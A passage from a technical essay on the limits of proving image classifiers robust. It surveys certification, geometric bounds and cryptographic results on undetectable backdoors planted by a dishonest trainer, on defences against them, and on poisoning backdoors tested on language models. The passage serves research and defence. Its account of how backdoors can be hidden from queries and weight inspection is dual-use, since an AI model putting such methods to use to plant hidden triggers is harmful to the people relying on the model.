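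Other kinds of noise give certificates for other sets of changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes smoothing to also cover attacks on training labels. Every version still requires a stated distance, in this case between the noise distributions before and after the attack.

Shifts are easy to cover separately, because a program can test all 121 ways to move an image by at most five whole pixels in each direction. But people also recognise a bird from behind, at dusk or in a woodcut, and somebody would have to describe each of these changes too. Theoretical bounds are also limited to the changes somebody has described. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) derives an upper limit on a model's average loss under attack, but it assumes that the permitted changes form the same convex set around every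 input. A shift changes different pixels in every picture, so no small set of this kind includes it.

### Describing every bird

To prove that a model never makes a confident mistake on an unambiguous input, one would need a formal description of which pictures people would call a bird and which they would call a bicycle. That description would already be enough to build a perfect entry in the bird-or-bicycle contest. If one program accepted exactly the bird pictures and another exactly the bicycle pictures, a defender could answer "bird" when the first accepts, "bicycle" when the second does, and abstain otherwise. This defender would answer every unambiguous picture and never make a confident mistake.

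Specifications are usually easier to write than programs. For example, it is easy to define a sorted list without knowing how to sort one quickly, and the definition is useful because a program can check an answer against it. But to check the answer "bird", a program has to find out whether the picture shows a bird, which is the original task.

A generative model offers a way to describe pictures without recognising them. Let $G$ be a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a bird. Feeding its output to the classifier $f$ makes one larger network with input $z$, so a verifier could in principle prove that

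$$f(G(z))=\text{bird}\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in a stated range.}$$

Such a proof could cover changes of pose and lighting that nobody had listed. Its value would depend on whether people see a bird in every picture $G$ produces, and whether $G$ can produce every bird picture an attacker might submit. The verifier can't prove either, because both depend on facts about people and the world. In the attack by Song and colleagues, crowd workers didn't always see the digit that the generator was meant to produce. An attacker could also submit a photograph that $G$ might not be able to produce.

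If both claims were true, $G$ would also provide a very slow classifier. Given a picture, a program could search for a $z$ that produces it and answer "bird" if it found one.

One could also train a network to predict how similar two pictures look to people, and certify all pictures within a certain distance of a photograph by its measure. That set might include a shifted copy and exclude the pineapple, which no norm ball can do. But the guarantee would rely on the network predicting people's judgments correctly, even on pictures that an attacker chose because the network gets them wrong. A network that never made such errors would again solve the classification task.

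These arguments still allow useful certificates for *parts* of $U$. A proof that covers small pixel changes, shifts and images from a good generator would rule out many attacks, but it would leave $W_U$ undetermined, because an attacker needs only one failure outside the parts it covers.

### How close the errors must be

Some theorems place a limit on robustness whatever the model. One is the limit on how far a typical point of the inner sphere can be from an error, which is about 0.25 at an error rate of 1 in 100 million. For comparison, two random points of the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The argument in outline is as follows:

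1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. Across random points, each coordinate is roughly normally distributed around zero.
2. For a given error rate, the errors are as far as possible from the average point if they form a single cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. This is a known theorem of geometry. Any other arrangement brings some errors closer.
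3. Let the cap contain the points whose first coordinate exceeds $\alpha/\sqrt{500}$. A normal variable is more than 5.6 standard deviations above its mean about once in 100 million draws, so $\alpha\approx5.6$ and the cap begins where the first coordinate is $5.6\times0.045\approx0.25$.
4. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.25 from the cap.

In their appendix, Gilmer and colleagues multiply the distance in the last step by $\sqrt2$, which would give 0.35, but their graphs omit this factor. The graphs are right, because the straight-line distance from the sphere's equator to the cap is 0.253.

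The theorem shows that any model of the spheres with a small but nonzero error rate must make some errors near ordinary points. It doesn't rule out a model with no errors, such as the quadratic network with all its coefficients in range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for building an almost perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model would have no adversarial examples on the spheres if it treated all rotations of a point alike.

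But ordinary training may not preserve such a solution. Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with every coefficient correct, then trained it further on a million points. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which it can do by making a few rare points worse.

The distances don't carry over to natural images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with MNIST digits by making a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most. About 1% of digits lay beyond the cut, but the average digit was 6.59 away from it. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average digit was only 1.3 away from the nearest error. Errors on digits could therefore be about five times as far away without being rarer. Adversarial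 training had already increased robustness without reducing ordinary error.

Similar theorems exist for other simple distributions. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are random strings of $n$ bits. If a classifier errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker can reach an error from an average string by changing about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits, or 117 bits when $n$ is 10,000. They say that current results of this kind don't cover distributions that generate images or voices, but might extend to real data if a smooth generative model could produce that data from simple random inputs.

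*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews results showing that adversarial examples are inevitable when the data are spread out enough, even for perfect classifiers. If "perfect" means that the classifier labels every input correctly, then altering an input changes its label only if its true class changes too, and the altered input would not count toward $W_U$. The paper also reviews a result showing that adversarial examples are *not* inevitable if each class occupies a small enough region. Geometry alone can't show whether photographs meet this condition.

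### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a different kind of limit, on what anyone can learn by testing a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company may be dishonest and install a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter any input slightly and get whatever answer they want. They prove two main theorems:

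- Suppose that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption. Then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that the customer can't detect by querying the model. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
- Suppose that certain problems about lattices are hard, an assumption behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Then for one type of network with a single hidden layer, the customer can't detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

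"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The second theorem has a direct consequence for testing. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $T$ any efficient test that passes or fails a model. Then

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)\text{ passes}]-\Pr[T(h)\text{ passes}]\big|$$

is negligibly small. Suppose that the training procedure, when followed honestly, produced perfectly robust models, and that a test passed 99% of them. It would also pass about 99% of the backdoored ones, although each of those has an error close to every ordinary input. This applies to attacks, to statistical estimates and to tests that nobody has invented yet. Average error gives no warning either, because the altered inputs almost never occur by chance.

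A sound verifier never certifies a model that has errors in the set, so it cannot certify the backdoored models. If it is also efficient, it must fail to certify almost all of the honest models too. Interval arithmetic also failed to certify the tiny network, which had no errors within the permitted changes. The theorem shows that for some networks no efficient sound verifier can avoid such failures.

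The result concerns only a malicious trainer, and doesn't show that the weaknesses of honestly trained models are hard to find. Attackers routinely find those without a key. No known training procedure produces perfectly robust image classifiers, so the comparison between $h$ and $\tilde h$ is hypothetical for now. The stronger theorem covers networks whose hidden layer stays random, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the usual training of all the weights by gradient descent. A backdoor that can't be detected by queries alone might still be visible to someone who reads the weights.

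The customer could check the training instead of the model by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing this proof would take the company considerably more work than the training. The proof also wouldn't help a customer who relies on the company to decide how to train the model. Training the delivered model a little further may not work either, because a company can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

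### Removing a weakness without finding it

A customer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the model's outputs over random points around each input, much as in randomized smoothing. The averaged model can't change its output sharply within the chosen distance, whoever trained the original. If the true labels also vary smoothly, the averaged model is about as accurate as the original. But the customer has to choose the distance, and a company that knows the distance can build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

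Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a further weakness of averaging a model's answers over the points around an input. A malicious trainer who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the model on all the points around it, so that averaging over them gives a stable wrong answer. The model's average accuracy barely changes, because these points make up a tiny share of all inputs.

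One method queries the model far from the input in question. It builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting a faulty program without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate $x+y$, we choose a random $u$, have the program calculate $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two results. The $u$ cancels out. All three answers are right with probability $0.85^3$, or 61%. Repeating this 101 times with a new $u$ each time and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less.

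The same approach works for a model if the correct labels follow a rule that relates the label of one input to the labels of others. Labels close to a linear function of the input have this property. The defender can choose the other inputs so that each one looks like an ordinary random input. To corrupt the answer, the trainer would have to make the model wrong on a large share of ordinary inputs, which would show up as poor average accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for labels close to linear functions, to polynomials, and to a class of functions on bits that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantees require no assumption about the model beyond what the defender can test, and the defender only needs to query it.

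They also show that no such method can work for every distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody knows a rule of this kind for birds and bicycles. Even when the method removes the backdoor, it guarantees only that the answers will be essentially those of a clean model, which can still make errors and be vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise the attack when it arrives. In their game, the attacker chooses a distribution and a function $f$. An input, the trigger, is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives a full description of one function and a single input, and has to tell whether they are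 $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The defender trains new functions on random inputs labelled by the suspect function. If each training sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, it has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the altered ones. The defender raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input in question. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.015% of the time.

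The answer changes when computing time is limited. An efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, there is no efficient defence for the class of arbitrary circuits of moderate size. One of these assumptions is that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

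For some classes, defence takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and a random bit string reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-40}$. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth 20 or less in both the original and the altered tree, the two trees would differ on at least $2^{-40}$ of all inputs, which is more than $\varepsilon$ allows. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf deeper than 20 in the tree being run. This happens for less than 0.05% of ordinary inputs. The defender misses the trigger only if it reached a leaf deeper than 20 in the original tree, which is equally rare.

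These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, but not the distribution or the correct labels. Neither model describes the bird-or-bicycle contest, where the attacker starts from an honestly trained classifier and searches for any picture it misclassifies.

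How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of some of its training data, and who wants the model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples also learns it, so a defender with as many examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

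The defender needs representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an attacker who rarely uses it will leave few to collect. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit a model's weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so the undetectable backdoors described in 2022 remain possible.
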